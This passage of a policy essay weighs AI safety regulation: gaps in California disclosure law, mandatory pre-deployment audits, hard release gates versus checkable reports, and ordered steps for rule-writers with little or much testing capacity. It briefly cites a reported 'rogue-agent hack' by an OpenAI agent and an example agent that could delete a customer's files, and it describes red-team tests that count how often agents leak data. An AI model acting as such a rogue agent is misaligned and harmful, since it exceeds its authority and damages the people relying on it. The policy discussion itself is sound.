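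Disclosure laws also have gaps. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's rogue-agent hack. Moses notes that no Californian law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* argues that lighter regulation can't replace such a standard, and proposes an independent audit, a power to block releases that fail it, and incident reports afterwards.

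Amodei supported transparency laws while the risks were still vague, because a rule written too early might have demanded pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for compulsory outside tests and a government power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns against overly broad regulatory power as well. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators as parts of a single law. Karpf would answer that such proposals suit Anthropic, which already does much of what they require. That is a good reason to examine the details closely, though a rule that suits its proposer can still be a good one.

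Whether a hard gate or a report is better depends on what testers can measure. They can attack an agent and count how often it leaks data, so a gate against data theft can be based on a fairly reliable result. Nobody can yet tell as confidently whether AI has doubled a company's rate of research, so a hard gate there would depend mostly on the judgement of the people it would restrain. For such dangers, a report that outsiders can check is probably more useful for now, provided that lying in it is penalised, as it is in a securities filing.

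### What to do first

Testing capacity limits what a gate can achieve, whatever its wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could launch anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. If a team needs six weeks to test each model and 20 models arrive in a year, it can finish about eight, and the other 12 launch untested. If developers had to wait instead, useful products would be delayed, and the agency would soon face heavy pressure to approve them with little scrutiny.

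A rule-writer with little testing capacity should begin with whatever an assessor can check without mounting an attack:

1. Name the conditions that no mitigation can excuse, and assess products by what their parts do together. This costs little and closes the cheapest exits.
2. Give credit only for a short list of measures with a good record, such as a blocked network connection, and not for anything the developer describes as equivalent. Cyber Essentials suggests that a list like this can work with modest checks. It will sometimes exclude a better idea, so the list needs regular revision.
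3. Leave liability in place, and require insurance from companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause.
4. Make developers register which condition they claim to have removed and how, where customers and researchers can see it.
5. End the credit after a year or after any major change to the product.
6. Spend the few available tests on random inspections, with penalties large enough to make up for how rare they are.

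A rule-writer who lacks good tests should leave out percentage floors and graded duties, because a developer who claims 80% will look the same as one who achieves it.

With plenty of testing capacity, the order changes, because measured results can do much of the work that fixed lists and exclusions do in the first case:

1. Set a floor on tested effectiveness, somewhat above the level really needed, and test each measure switched on and off with attacks the developer hasn't seen. In the example this step alone replaces the filter with the list.
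2. Give the tester power to hold back a release that fails, and let developers submit safeguards well before launch so that the test doesn't become the delay.
3. Where nobody can remove a condition cleanly, require two barriers and give credit for their joint result.
4. Return without warning, and end the credit early if the result has fallen.
5. Add lighter duties for lower residual risk once repeated tests of the same product give similar answers.
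6. Keep the exclusions and the liability for harms the tests don't cover. The list in the example would pass every test for data theft, and the agent could still delete the customer's files.
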